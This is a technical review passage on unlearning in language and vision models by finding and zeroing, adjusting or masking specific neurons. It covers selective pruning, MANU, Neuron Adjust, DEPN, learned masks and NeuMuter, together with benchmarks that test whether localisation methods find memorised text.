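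Pochinkov and Schoots tested the method on four families of language models: OPT and Galactica from Meta, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, and RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The largest model had just under seven billion parameters. For general text they used the Pile, a large public collection, after filtering out most of its code. They estimated the activity measures from 100,000 token predictions and found that larger samples made the pruning more precise but slower. They ran all the experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

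In each step, the researchers zeroed the 2% of feed-forward neurons with the highest scores, based on mean absolute activation. They then measured the remaining neurons' activity again, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a removed part. After 50 steps, no feed-forward neurons were left. Choosing all the neurons in advance from the intact model's activity worked about as well at first, but later the model's accuracy on code sometimes rose as they removed more neurons.

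When pruning had reduced OPT-6.7B's accuracy at predicting the next token of general text by 20%, its accuracy on code had fallen by about 80%. At a 5% drop on general text, the drop on code was about 35%. Perplexity on code rose 64-fold by the time perplexity on general text had doubled.

So the pruning was clearly selective, but few users would accept a model that had lost a fifth of its general accuracy. The decline was also fairly continuous, as we would expect if knowledge were spread across many neurons, but a mediocre ranking of the neurons would produce the same pattern. Localized storage could produce it too, because programming is a collection of many smaller skills and facts, each of which could have its own small group of neurons.

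Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. In *LLM Modularity*, an earlier report on the method, Pochinkov plots accuracy on the specific task against accuracy on the general one as pruning proceeds. Random pruning lowers both together, giving a roughly diagonal line, while a perfect separation would trace two sides of a rectangle. Pochinkov converts the area under the curve into a percentage, where 0% is the diagonal and 100% is the rectangle. For code and general text, larger models reached about 65% to 75% and smaller ones 45% to 65%. For Python and other code, larger models reached only 20% to 35% and smaller ones 0% to 20%. Pochinkov describes the metric as flawed, but the difference between the two tasks is large.

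An obvious explanation is that the same neurons serve Python and other languages, but activity alone is weak evidence for this. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) applied the same ratio to Mistral 7B, a language model, and to a vision transformer, which processes images. Pruning for one subject had side effects on related subjects, as would be expected if they shared neurons. But the neurons selected for different subjects overlapped in a similar pattern in untrained models with random weights. So two texts activate the same neurons partly because the texts are alike. The loss of accuracy after zeroing is better evidence of shared neurons, because a random network has no learned ability that zeroing could remove.

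Shared neurons can greatly outnumber specialised ones. In OLMo-1b, a model with about one billion parameters, *SIMU* (2025) identified 1,768 neurons that were active only for the forget set and 14,968 that were active for both sets. The forget and retain sets in that benchmark contain very similar examples. SIMU retrains only the selected neurons, and it worked better when they included the shared ones. That result may not carry over to pruning, because zeroing a neuron also removes its other functions, which retraining can preserve.

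### Attention neurons and dropout

Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned the attention part of each block, where a "neuron" is one number in the output of an attention head, just before the weights that return the output to the token's vector. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the accuracy lost on code and on general text at any of the 50 steps. A larger gap means more selective pruning.

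| Neurons pruned | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons were more specialised in three of the models. In Pythia the two kinds of neuron were nearly tied. When accuracy was measured without the 50 most common tokens, Pythia's feed-forward neurons were slightly ahead, with a gap of 38.7 compared with 37.4. Removing whole attention heads from Pythia gave a gap of only 18.9 on the same measure, so heads seem too coarse a unit for selective removal.

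Pythia is also the only one of the four models trained without dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step (10% in the other three). Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate, because a network that keeps losing random neurons should learn to duplicate its skills. Their results suggested the opposite, and they now suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised. They cite an earlier finding that dropout suppresses superposition, in which a network represents many unrelated features with the same neurons. They also propose adding dropout to attention neurons to make those more specialised too.

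The evidence for this idea is weak. It comes from a single model without dropout, Pythia, which also differs from the others in other ways, including its training data. Pythia also has the highest attention score of the four, which a lack of dropout in the feed-forward layers does not obviously explain. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with dropout and once without. If the idea is right, selective pruning should work less well on the many later models trained without dropout.

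The choice among the four activity measures mattered little for OPT's feed-forward neurons but substantially for Galactica's. Mean absolute activation was the most reliable of these rules of thumb overall, but their ranking depends on what the researcher wants to remove. When the researchers reversed the task and tried to remove general text while keeping code, mean absolute activation was no longer the best for feed-forward neurons, and some of the attention methods did worse than random pruning.

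### Toxic comments and image classes

Pochinkov and Schoots next tried to stop models from writing toxic comments. Their two datasets were online comments rated toxic and online comments rated civil. They tested each model by having it continue the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" 1,000 times and counting the toxic results with an automatic classifier. In GPT2-Large, pruning 6.5% of the attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 3.5% to 0.3% and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18.0 to 18.5. An earlier method based on fine-tuning had reduced the toxic share from 4.8% to 0.8% with the same increase in perplexity.

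In LLaMA 2 7B, pruning 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons reduced the share of toxic comments from 1.5% to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But the unpruned model had produced only 15 toxic comments out of 1,000, even after the researchers changed the prompt because the original one rarely produced toxic comments from this model.

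The method also worked on a vision transformer that sorts the images of CIFAR-100, a standard dataset, into 100 classes. The aim was to make it forget the class "rocket". The last column below gives the success rate of a membership inference attack, which predicts whether particular rocket images were in the training data.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy on rockets | Accuracy on other classes | Attack success |
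|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 89.8% | 98.6% |
| Retraining without rockets | 0.0% | 90.1% | 3.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the other classes | 60.1% | 85.5% | 1.2% |
| Selective synaptic dampening, which weakens individual weights | 0.0% | 88.9% | 0.8% |
| Selective pruning | 0.0% | 89.4% | 3.8% |

For mushrooms, pruning reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 3.0% and left accuracy on the other classes at 89.5%. These results are much cleaner than those for code, and the pruned model is close to one never trained on rockets. However, an image class is a narrower target than programming, and the model only has to name the class, so the two cases are not very comparable. In a larger experiment with 1,000 image classes, recognising birds was also easy to separate from recognising everything else.

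Pochinkov and Schoots think pruning is more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. The direct test would be to train the pruned model briefly on the forget set and see how quickly the ability returns, but they did not do this because of the cost of retraining language models. They also leave open whether a model that becomes less accurate on code has lost knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text in the format of code.

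### When a few neurons break the model

After the successful first step in LLaMA 2, Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the same proportions again, and the model's MMLU accuracy dropped to 0% while its perplexity rose above 100,000. This did not happen when they pruned only attention neurons. They suspect that the second step removed a few "critical" feed-forward neurons with very large activations, which interact with layer normalisation, the step that rescales each token's vector.

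Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found something similar in Gemma-2b, Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b and Llama-3-70b. Selective pruning removed grade-school mathematics and kept Python programming. When they tried to remove programming and keep mathematics, the models produced nonsense even with 0.01% of the neurons pruned, which is about 35 neurons in Llama-2-7b.

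Li and colleagues attribute the failure to neurons that mathematics and programming share. That may be part of the cause, but the ratio should give a low score to any neuron that is equally active on both. Pochinkov and Schoots's explanation for the collapse they observed seems to fit better. Removing 35 neurons made the model produce nonsense, which suggests that some of them are necessary for producing any text at all, not that they store the ability to program. Such a neuron can still have a high score if it is more active on code than on mathematics, because the score doesn't measure the damage that removing it would do.

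### MANU: models that use images and text

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) adapts the ratio to models that accept images as well as text. After training to forget a person, such a model may no longer answer questions accompanied by the person's photograph but still answer the same questions when given only text. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of input activate different neurons, so a method that uses only one kind will miss some of them.

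Their method, MANU, covers the feed-forward neurons in both the language part and the vision part of the model. It also has four measures of importance, and three of them compare a neuron's activity on inputs that combine an image with text (marked m) and on inputs of text alone (marked t):

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|\bar Z_m - \bar Z_t|}{\bar Z_m + \bar Z_t + \epsilon} \qquad I_{\text{freq}} = \frac{|N_m - N_t|}{N_m + N_t + \epsilon} \qquad I_{\text{rms}} = \sqrt{\frac{|Z^2_m - Z^2_t|}{Z^2_m + Z^2_t + \epsilon}}$$

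Here Z̄ is the neuron's mean absolute activation, N is the number of inputs on which its absolute activation exceeds a threshold, and Z² is the sum of its squared activations. The fourth measure, I_var, is a sum of the variances of the neuron's activation on the two kinds of input, with a square root and no denominator. MANU adds the four measures for each dataset. The formula contains no weights, although Liu and colleagues call it a weighted combination. MANU then divides the total for the forget set by the total for the retain set, as in selective pruning, and zeroes the neurons with the highest scores.

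This small change to the formulas greatly alters what they measure. In selective pruning, a neuron is important to a dataset if it is active on it. In the first three terms of MANU, a neuron is important to a dataset if its activity *differs* between images and text. Two examples show how far apart these can be, using only mean absolute activation and ignoring ε:

| | Forget set: image and text / text only | Retain set: image and text / text only | Selective pruning score | MANU score from I_abs alone |
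|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2.0 / 2.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 2.0 ÷ 0.1 = 20 | 0 |
| Neuron B | 0.3 / 0.1 | 2.2 / 1.8 | 0.2 ÷ 2.0 = 0.1 | 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5 |

Neuron A is 20 times as active on the people the model should forget as on the people it should remember, but it scores 0 because its activity is the same with or without a photograph. Neuron B is ten times as active on the people the model should remember, yet it scores 5, so the three terms would remove it first. This is odd because the method is meant to delete knowledge of a person in both forms, so it should find neurons that represent the person in both.

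The variance term adds the variances for the two kinds of input instead of subtracting them, so it is large for any neuron whose activation varies a lot, even if it varies equally on both. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as a measure of how differently a neuron responds to the two. The term also has no upper limit, whereas each of the other terms lies between 0 and 1.

As a result, the variance term can dominate the sum. Suppose the first three terms add up to 2.4 on the forget set and 0.6 on the retain set. If the variance term is 0.1 on both, the neuron's score is 2.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 3.6. If the variance term is 20 on both, the score is 22.4 ÷ 20.6, or about 1.1, and the comparison between images and text hardly affects it.

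This flaw may help the method. If the variance term dominates for most neurons, MANU mostly ranks them by how much more they vary on the forget set than on the retain set. This is close to selective pruning with the standard deviation, and it would restore neuron A's high score if the neuron's variance followed its activity. Liu and colleagues did not test the terms separately, so we cannot tell from their results which of them made the method effective.

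### What MANU removed

The test material was MLLMU-Bench, a set of questions about 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities. Half the questions come with an image and half are text only. Liu and colleagues started from models that had learned the invented profiles and tried to remove 5%, 10% or 15% of them. They also asked about the removed people with altered photographs and reworded questions. These are the results on multiple-choice questions for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the forget set was 10% of the profiles, or 50 people:

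| Neurons zeroed | Forget set | Forget set, altered | Retain set | Real celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 47.4% | 46.7% | 51.8% |
| 2% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| 5% | 37.8% | 35.5% | 41.6% | 45.0% |
| 10% | 34.8% | 32.9% | 34.2% | 43.1% |

Zeroing 2% of the neurons lowered accuracy by about 11 points on the forget set and about 2 on the retain set. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount on the altered questions as on the originals, so the effect did not depend on one wording or one photograph. Liu and colleagues report that the drop was similar with and without images, while methods based on further training did better with images than without.

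The experiment did not include pruning of randomly chosen neurons as a comparison. The retain set partly makes up for this, because the people to forget were a random sample of the same 500, so random pruning should harm both groups about equally. The nine-point gap is therefore good evidence that the scores pick out something specific to the forgotten people.

The gap almost disappears at higher pruning rates. Raising the rate from 2% to 10% lowered the model's score by another 3.6 points on the forget set and another 10.7 on the retain set. With 10% of its neurons zeroed, the model had lost about 14 points on the people it should forget and about 12 on those it should remember. On fill-in-the-blank questions, it lost more on the retain set than on the forget set. Liu and colleagues explain that higher rates remove neurons that matter less to the forget set but are essential to other data.

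The steep start followed by indiscriminate damage suggests that the useful part of the ranking is near the top. The language part of LLaVA-1.5-7B has the same layout as Llama-2-7B, so 2% of its neurons is about 7,000, or 140 for each of the 50 people. The result therefore doesn't show that only a few neurons hold the knowledge about each person.

The scores suggest that the method also did not remove the knowledge completely. The pruned model still answered 38.4% of the questions about the forgotten people correctly. The results do not include the accuracy of a model that never saw the profiles, so it is hard to tell how much of this was knowledge rather than guessing. Free-form answers give clearer evidence. On a scale from 1 to 10, their factual accuracy fell from 6.40 to 3.48 for the forgotten people at the 2% rate, compared with a fall from 5.44 to 5.35 on the retain set.

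MANU compares well with the alternatives that Liu and colleagues tried. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on the forget set, removed less than MANU and did more damage to the retain set, leaving accuracy at 43.9% on the forget set and 41.9% on the retain set. With 15% of the profiles to forget, gradient ascent removed slightly more than MANU (40.9% accuracy against 42.1%) but did much more damage to the retain set (40.4% against 46.9%). Liu and colleagues call their work a preliminary study and did not test whether an attacker could recover the profiles. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) later reran MANU as a comparison for its own method.

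### Neuron Adjust: shifting activations instead of zeroing them

Li and colleagues argue that zeroing is too imprecise because most neurons have several functions. They examined two neurons in Gemma-2b-it, one in layer 0 and one in layer 17, and used GPT-4 to categorize the tokens that activated them. Both neurons responded strongly to programming keywords, operators and brackets, but also responded to numbers. Zeroing them to remove programming knowledge would therefore also remove something used in mathematics.

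Their alternative, Neuron Adjust, changes a neuron's value only when the value looks typical of the unwanted skill. It works on the pre-activation, the number that goes into the nonlinear function. The researchers first run the model on both datasets and fit a normal distribution to each neuron's pre-activations on each, with mean μ_f and standard deviation σ_f for the forget set, and μ_r and σ_r for the retain set. When the model is in use and a neuron has the value v, they compute the likelihood of v under both distributions, p_f and p_r. If p_r is at least as large, they leave v alone. Otherwise, with probability p_f / (p_f + p_r), they replace it with

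$$v' = \mu_r - \sigma_r \cdot \frac{v-\mu_f}{\sigma_f}$$

Suppose a neuron's activation has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 on code, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on mathematics. A value of 4 is one standard deviation above the code mean, which corresponds to 0.5 on mathematics. The method then reflects this value across the mathematics mean, giving −0.5. Li and colleagues describe the reflection as a penalty. Without it, the activation would still indicate, on a smaller scale, how far the input was from typical code.

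This resembles mean ablation, since the neuron receives a value that is normal for other data, but the neuron can still function as usual on mathematics. Li and colleagues also rank neurons by the difference μ_f − μ_r instead of a ratio. A neuron with means of 10 and 8 would come before one with means of 0.8 and 0.1, because the differences are 2 and 0.7. Ranking by ratio would reverse the order.

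The researchers adjusted the top 0.5%, 1.5% or 3% of neurons to remove either mathematics or programming. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the unwanted skill, with little effect on MMLU and a slight loss in programming when that was the skill they wanted to keep. Unlike selective pruning, the method could remove programming without making the model produce nonsense. This suggests that setting neurons to zero contributed to the damage in selective pruning, although the two methods also choose different neurons. The figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers ran each experiment three times and reported the best result.

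In Llama-3-8b, Neuron Adjust removed English, Spanish or Hindi without much harm to other languages, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic considerably harmed at least one other. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses a shared set of neuron values for these languages. If so, a gentler intervention reduces the harm from overlap but doesn't eliminate it.

Neuron Adjust treats each neuron separately, which they see as a limitation. Their second method, Key Space Detection, uses all the activations in a layer together. For each neuron, it takes the range within α standard deviations of the neuron's mean activation on the forget set. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. If a query's activations fall inside the box, the system stops the model and returns "Your query is not valid." In the last layer of Llama-3-8b, a box built from mathematics questions contained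 nearly all mathematics questions at α = 15, and no programming questions fell inside it until α was above 20.

In Llama-3-70b, using this method to block mathematics and programming at once reduced accuracy from 47.5% to 8.1% on mathematics and from 61.1% to 0.5% on programming, while MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 64.9% to 64.8%. This is evidence that considering neurons jointly separates two skills better than considering them one at a time. But the method separates them by detecting the type of question, which requires no information about where the model stores the answer.

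Both of Li and colleagues' methods also leave the weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can switch either method off and recover the skill. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* raises the same objection to unlearning methods that confine the change to an added component.

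## Finding the neurons that hold memorised text

Language models can repeat some of their training text word for word, including software licences, famous poems and people's phone numbers. Such text is convenient for unlearning experiments because a researcher can give the model the beginning of a passage and compare its continuation with the original, without having to decide what counts as knowing a fact.

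Exact repetition is a fragile measure of memorisation. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce about 10% to 20% of the sequences that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the same models. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences in hardware and code. If differences that small can break a word-for-word match, so can zeroing neurons, even when it removes little of the memorised text. Most of the experiments below use measures that give partial credit for inexact matches.

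### DEPN: adding up scores over a private sequence

Dai and colleagues' score handles a single missing word, but a name or phone number usually takes several tokens. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, extended the score to whole sequences. The probability that a model produces the private tokens y₁, y₂ and so on after a context X is the product of their separate probabilities. The score of a neuron w is

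$$\mathrm{Att}(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{|Y|}\mathrm{Attr}_i(w)$$

where Attr_i(w) is Dai and colleagues' score for the private token y_i. Wu and colleagues present this sum as the score for the whole product, but the derivative of a product is not the sum of the derivatives. What they compute is how much the token probabilities would fall in total if someone zeroed the neuron alone.

The difference can change which neuron ranks higher. Suppose a private sequence has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so the model produces both with probability 0.09. Zeroing neuron A lowers the first probability to 0.6, and zeroing neuron B lowers the second to 0. A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.1, so A ranks higher. But zeroing A only lowers the probability of the whole sequence to 0.06, while zeroing B lowers it to 0.

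To test the method, the researchers trained BERT-base on the Enron emails, a collection of over 500,000 messages that became public during a legal investigation of the company. They then tried to remove 20 phone numbers. Each number "voted" for neurons according to their scores, and the researchers zeroed the 200 neurons with the most votes. They measured leakage with exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible sequences}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true one})$$

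A phone number that the model ranks first among 1,024 candidates has an exposure of 10, and each doubling of its rank lowers the exposure by 1. Zeroing the 200 neurons reduced the average exposure from 15.74 to 9.78, so a typical number fell about 60-fold in the ranking. Perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. In a model not trained on the emails, the exposure was 1.58, so much of the memorisation remained after zeroing.

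Zeroing randomly chosen neurons in that experiment also reduced exposure, by about half as much as DEPN did. Exposure started at 15.54 and fell to 9.78 with DEPN, to 10.75 with Dai and colleagues' original score, and to 12.48 with random neurons. The choice of neurons clearly matters, but this model's recall of phone numbers was also easy to disturb.

The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. In one test, all the phone numbers had followed the words "Contact me at" in training. With that prompt, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77. With "My phone number is" it fell only from 13.41 to 12.96, and with "You can call me at" from 13.04 to 12.84. An attacker can choose the prompt, and with some prompts the number was nearly as exposed as before, though Wu and colleagues count the result as robustness because exposure fell every time. Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2024), who introduced a later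 neuron-editing method called *REVS*, warn that extraction attacks can bypass earlier unlearning and editing methods.

DEPN also failed on larger batches. For 1,000 private items, the researchers zeroed 2,000 neurons, about 5% of the total. Exposure fell only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose to 3.81. Wu, Dong and colleagues report in a follow-up, *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models*, that protecting some private data can make other private data more exposed. They trace this to the amount of data targeted and the number of neurons edited.

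### Learning a switch for every neuron

A different approach is to search for a whole set of neurons at once. The researcher gives each neuron a switch s_i and multiplies its activation by it, so the layer's output becomes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i s_i\,m_i\,v_i$$

A switch set to 1 leaves its neuron unchanged, and a switch set to 0 zeroes it. Training adjusts only the switches, together called a mask, and leaves the model's weights fixed.

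Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, used such a mask to remove names, email addresses and other personal details. Their training alternates between two goals. In one step, it minimises the log-probability of the private tokens:

$$\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{private}}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\eta R$$

In the other, it minimises the usual language-modelling loss, so that the model can still predict text:

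$$-\sum_{t}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})+\eta R$$

R rises with the share of neurons switched off, and η sets the size of the penalty for each one. Without this penalty, training would not favour a small set.

The difficulty is that training works by making small changes and following the gradient, whereas a switch that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change slightly. Trying every combination is also impossible, since even 100 neurons have 2¹⁰⁰ of them. Chen, Hu and colleagues therefore use a relaxation called the hard concrete distribution, in which each switch is random and training adjusts a number α_i that controls how likely it is to be on. At each step, the computer draws u_i uniformly between 0 and 1 and calculates

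$$r_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i}+\log\alpha_i\Big)\right),\qquad s_i=\min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ r_i(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The usual constants, γ = −0.1 and ζ = 1.1, stretch r_i to the range from −0.1 to 1.1. The second formula then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many switches are exactly 0 or 1, while those in between still provide a gradient.

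The penalty needs a gradient as well. The number of switches that are off changes in jumps, but the probability that a switch is not fully off is a smooth function of α_i:

$$P(s_i>0)=\sigma\!\left(\log\alpha_i-\beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

With β = 0.3 and log α_i = 0, this probability is 0.67. The switch is fully off a third of the time, fully on a third of the time and in between the rest of the time. If training raises log α_i to 3, the switch is fully on in 91% of draws and fully off in about 2%. After training, the researchers remove the randomness and calculate one fixed value for each switch from its α_i.

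Learned masks can find groups of neurons that scoring neurons one at a time misses. In the toy network max(a, b), some random draws switch off both neurons at once, which lowers the output, so training can identify the pair as important.

### What the forgetting masks found

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested their masks on two GPT-Neo models, using the Enron emails and a collection of human rights court cases. The masks covered both the attention part of the model and the feed-forward neurons, but selected a much higher share of the feed-forward neurons. The table shows the percentage of tokens the model predicted correctly before and after the researchers switched off the selected neurons.

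| Model and text | Personal details | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| 125M parameters, court cases | 31.9 → 18.1 | 59.1 → 50.2 |
| 1.3B parameters, court cases | 63.3 → 20.0 | 80.0 → 74.7 |
| 125M parameters, emails | 45.8 → 5.6 | 55.6 → 52.4 |
| 1.3B parameters, emails | 52.2 → 17.7 | 67.1 → 63.2 |

The masks were selective in all four cases. They were least selective for the smaller model on court cases, which lost 14 points on personal details and 9 on everything else. The researchers controlled how many neurons were switched off through a penalty, η. As they lowered it on the court cases, the share of neurons switched off rose to 3.5%, and accuracy on personal details fell close to zero. But accuracy on other text began to decline once the share passed 2%, and no setting removed the details completely without this decline.

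The selected neurons were spread almost evenly over the layers. Masks trained on two different sets of dates selected largely the same neurons, while masks for dates shared fewer neurons with masks for names. Chen, Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons are specific to a category of information. The overlap between the date masks also suggests that the neurons are not specific to any one date. In one example, the edited model wrote "the" where the original model had given a person's name, which could mean that it had lost some of its general ability to produce names.

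Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, developed a similar method, NeuMuter, that requires only the text to be forgotten. Instead of a retain set, it uses "neighbours" of each passage. BERT replaces the tokens of the passage one at a time with its own guesses, which keeps the grammar and general subject but removes the specific content. The mask is then trained to minimise

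$$-\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neighbour}}+\eta R$$

The first term rewards a high loss on the forget set. The second is the KL divergence between the masked and unmasked model's predictions on the neighbours. It is meant to protect neurons that handle grammar and other general knowledge. Its weight λ is 500, compared with 5 for η.

Hou and colleagues used NeuMuter on GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, usually to remove 32 memorised passages of 200 tokens each. They continued until the model recalled each passage no better than it predicted an average unseen text. The largest model's accuracy on nine standard tasks fell by 0.1%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity on ordinary text was 17.9 after NeuMuter, compared with 246.4 after zeroing neurons chosen by integrated gradients. However, the two methods differ in more than how they choose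 neurons, because NeuMuter multiplies each selected neuron's output by a learned value between 0 and 1 instead of always zeroing it.

Hou and colleagues conclude that about one feed-forward neuron in a hundred holds memorised data. That number partly reflects their settings. Chen, Hu and colleagues' experiment showed that the size of the set depends on the penalty. It also depends on NeuMuter's cut-off rule, which ranks the learned values from lowest to highest, adds them up until they reach 5% of the total, and selects the neurons below that point.

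Many neurons in the selected one percent were unnecessary even for blocking the text, which makes it harder to interpret them as the place where the text is stored. The masks selected more neurons in the early blocks than in the later ones, but the early neurons contributed little. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, applying the mask to the first ten blocks reduced recall by 2.26%, compared with 55.03% for later blocks. Training a mask for only eight important blocks worked about as well as training one for the whole model.

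### Testing localisation against a known answer

None of these experiments can show whether the selected neurons are the right ones, because nobody knows where the model stored the text. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, solved this by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors at random and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. Their benchmark, called INJ for injection, scores a localisation method by recall, the share of the corresponding neurons that it finds.

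Their second test, the DEL benchmark, uses text that models had memorised in ordinary training. The researchers collected 505 sequences for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT2-XL, including quotations, poems, addresses, software licences and the digits of pi. The Pythia models are given the first 32 tokens of a sequence and have to produce the next 48 almost perfectly. The researchers zeroed the top-ranked neurons for one sequence at a time and measured accuracy on that sequence and on all the others. The other memorised sequences are a stricter retain set than general text because they show whether the neurons are specific to one sequence or are used for memorised text in general.

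They compared five methods:

- **Zero-out** zeroes each neuron separately and measures the increase in loss on the sequence.
- **Activations** multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. This avoids a weakness of selective pruning, which ignores the value vector.
- **Integrated gradients** works much as in Dai and colleagues' method, except that all the neurons in a layer rise from zero together.
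- **Slimming** trains a mask with values between 0 and 1 and a penalty on their sum.
- **Hard concrete** trains a mask with the relaxation described above.

The two masks are trained in the opposite direction from those of Chen, Hu and colleagues. Training minimises the loss on the memorised sequence while penalising every neuron that stays *on*. This searches for a small set of neurons sufficient to recall the text, and the deletion test then zeroes that set.

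These results are for the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Each method selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer. The INJ results are for sentences trained into 0.1% of the value vectors.

| Method | INJ: recall | DEL: accuracy on the target | DEL: accuracy on other memorised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 86.7% | −53.2 points | −10.5 points |
| Slimming | 73.9% | −45.1 | −7.0 |
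| Activations | 52.5% | −25.5 | −6.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | −30.3 | −2.1 |
| Zero-out | 26.6% | −25.9 | −2.5 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | −0.3 | −0.3 |

All five methods did far better than chance, and the learned masks did best on both tests. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons selected by hard concrete lowered accuracy on the target by 57.7 points. The masks were also much faster than the gradient method. For one sequence in that model, hard concrete took about a minute and integrated gradients took 43 minutes. Zero-out took 8.5 hours, so the researchers excluded it from the experiments on the largest model.

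Chang and colleagues think the masks outperform the other methods because training handles many neurons at once, while the other methods score each neuron separately. Zero-out supports this explanation, since it measures the exact effect of removing one neuron but is not the best predictor of the effect of removing many. Integrated gradients fits the explanation less well, because this version increases the activations of a layer's neurons together.

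The masks find more influential neurons, but not necessarily more specific ones. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, zeroing the top 0.1% of neurons ranked by hard concrete lowered the score on the target sequence by 29.0 points and on the other sequences by 3.7. Integrated gradients needed five times as many neurons for a similar drop on the target, 30.3 points, but the drop on the others was only 2.1. In the larger Pythia model, the two methods were about equally specific in the same comparison, with drops of 29.2 and 3.8 points for hard concrete and 32.3 and 4.9 for integrated gradients.

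No method removed one memorised sequence and left the rest intact. In the larger model, zeroing the 0.5% of neurons that hard concrete selected lowered accuracy on other memorised sequences by 14.7 points. In GPT2-XL, zeroing the neurons for one address also harmed recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The methods also could not separate the order of the zodiac signs from the order of the planets. They may be too imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, and the deletion test cannot distinguish these explanations.

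Chang and colleagues also tested whether one layer holds most of a sequence. They zeroed about 300 neurons in GPT2-XL, either spread over 47 layers (0.1% of each) or taken from a single layer. When they chose neurons by integrated gradients, the spread-out set damaged the target more than a set from any single layer except the first, where zeroing neurons also badly damaged the other sequences. With two of the other scores, zeroing five times as many neurons in a single layer still did less damage than zeroing the spread-out set, except near the bottom of the model. This is good evidence that memorised text relies on many layers, whatever share of each layer it needs.

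The INJ results are harder to apply to ordinary memorisation. The researchers trained each sentence separately into randomly chosen neurons, whereas a model normally learns a sentence along with the rest of its training text. They also note that some of the chosen neurons may not contribute to the memory, so a method could score lower for correctly leaving them out.

### Blocking recall without finding the text

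A mask trained to cause forgetting and a mask trained to keep recall can select different neurons, as the toy networks show. When the output is a × b, the forgetting mask zeroes only one neuron, because training penalises each zeroed neuron, but the recall mask has to keep both. When the output is max(a, b), the forgetting mask has to zero both neurons. The recall mask keeps only one, and zeroing that one alone in a deletion test would not change the output.

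Suppose recalling a passage requires 100 neurons and fails if any of them is missing. A forgetting mask could then block recall by zeroing one neuron and leaving the other 99 in place. NeuMuter's one percent is therefore an estimate of how many neurons it takes to interrupt recall, and the text could depend on many more.

Chang and colleagues argue that zeroing is better evidence of location than editing weights, because a researcher who can only zero neurons has little freedom to change the model's behaviour. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) provides direct evidence of the problem with editing. It found that a fact could be changed by editing weights in a different place from where existing methods located it. But a learned mask gives the researcher much more freedom than a fixed ranking. NeuMuter's mask for the 1.3-billion-parameter model has more than 100,000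 adjustable values, while the 32 passages contain only 6,400 tokens. With so many possible combinations of neurons, training could find one that disrupts those passages and spares the neighbours even if its neurons store none of the text.

Steering can block recall of memorised text even when researchers don't know where the text is stored. Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, asked the Gemma model for the opening lines of 40 famous books while adding randomly chosen features from sparse autoencoders to its activations. They report that this suppressed recall with little harm to the model's general performance.

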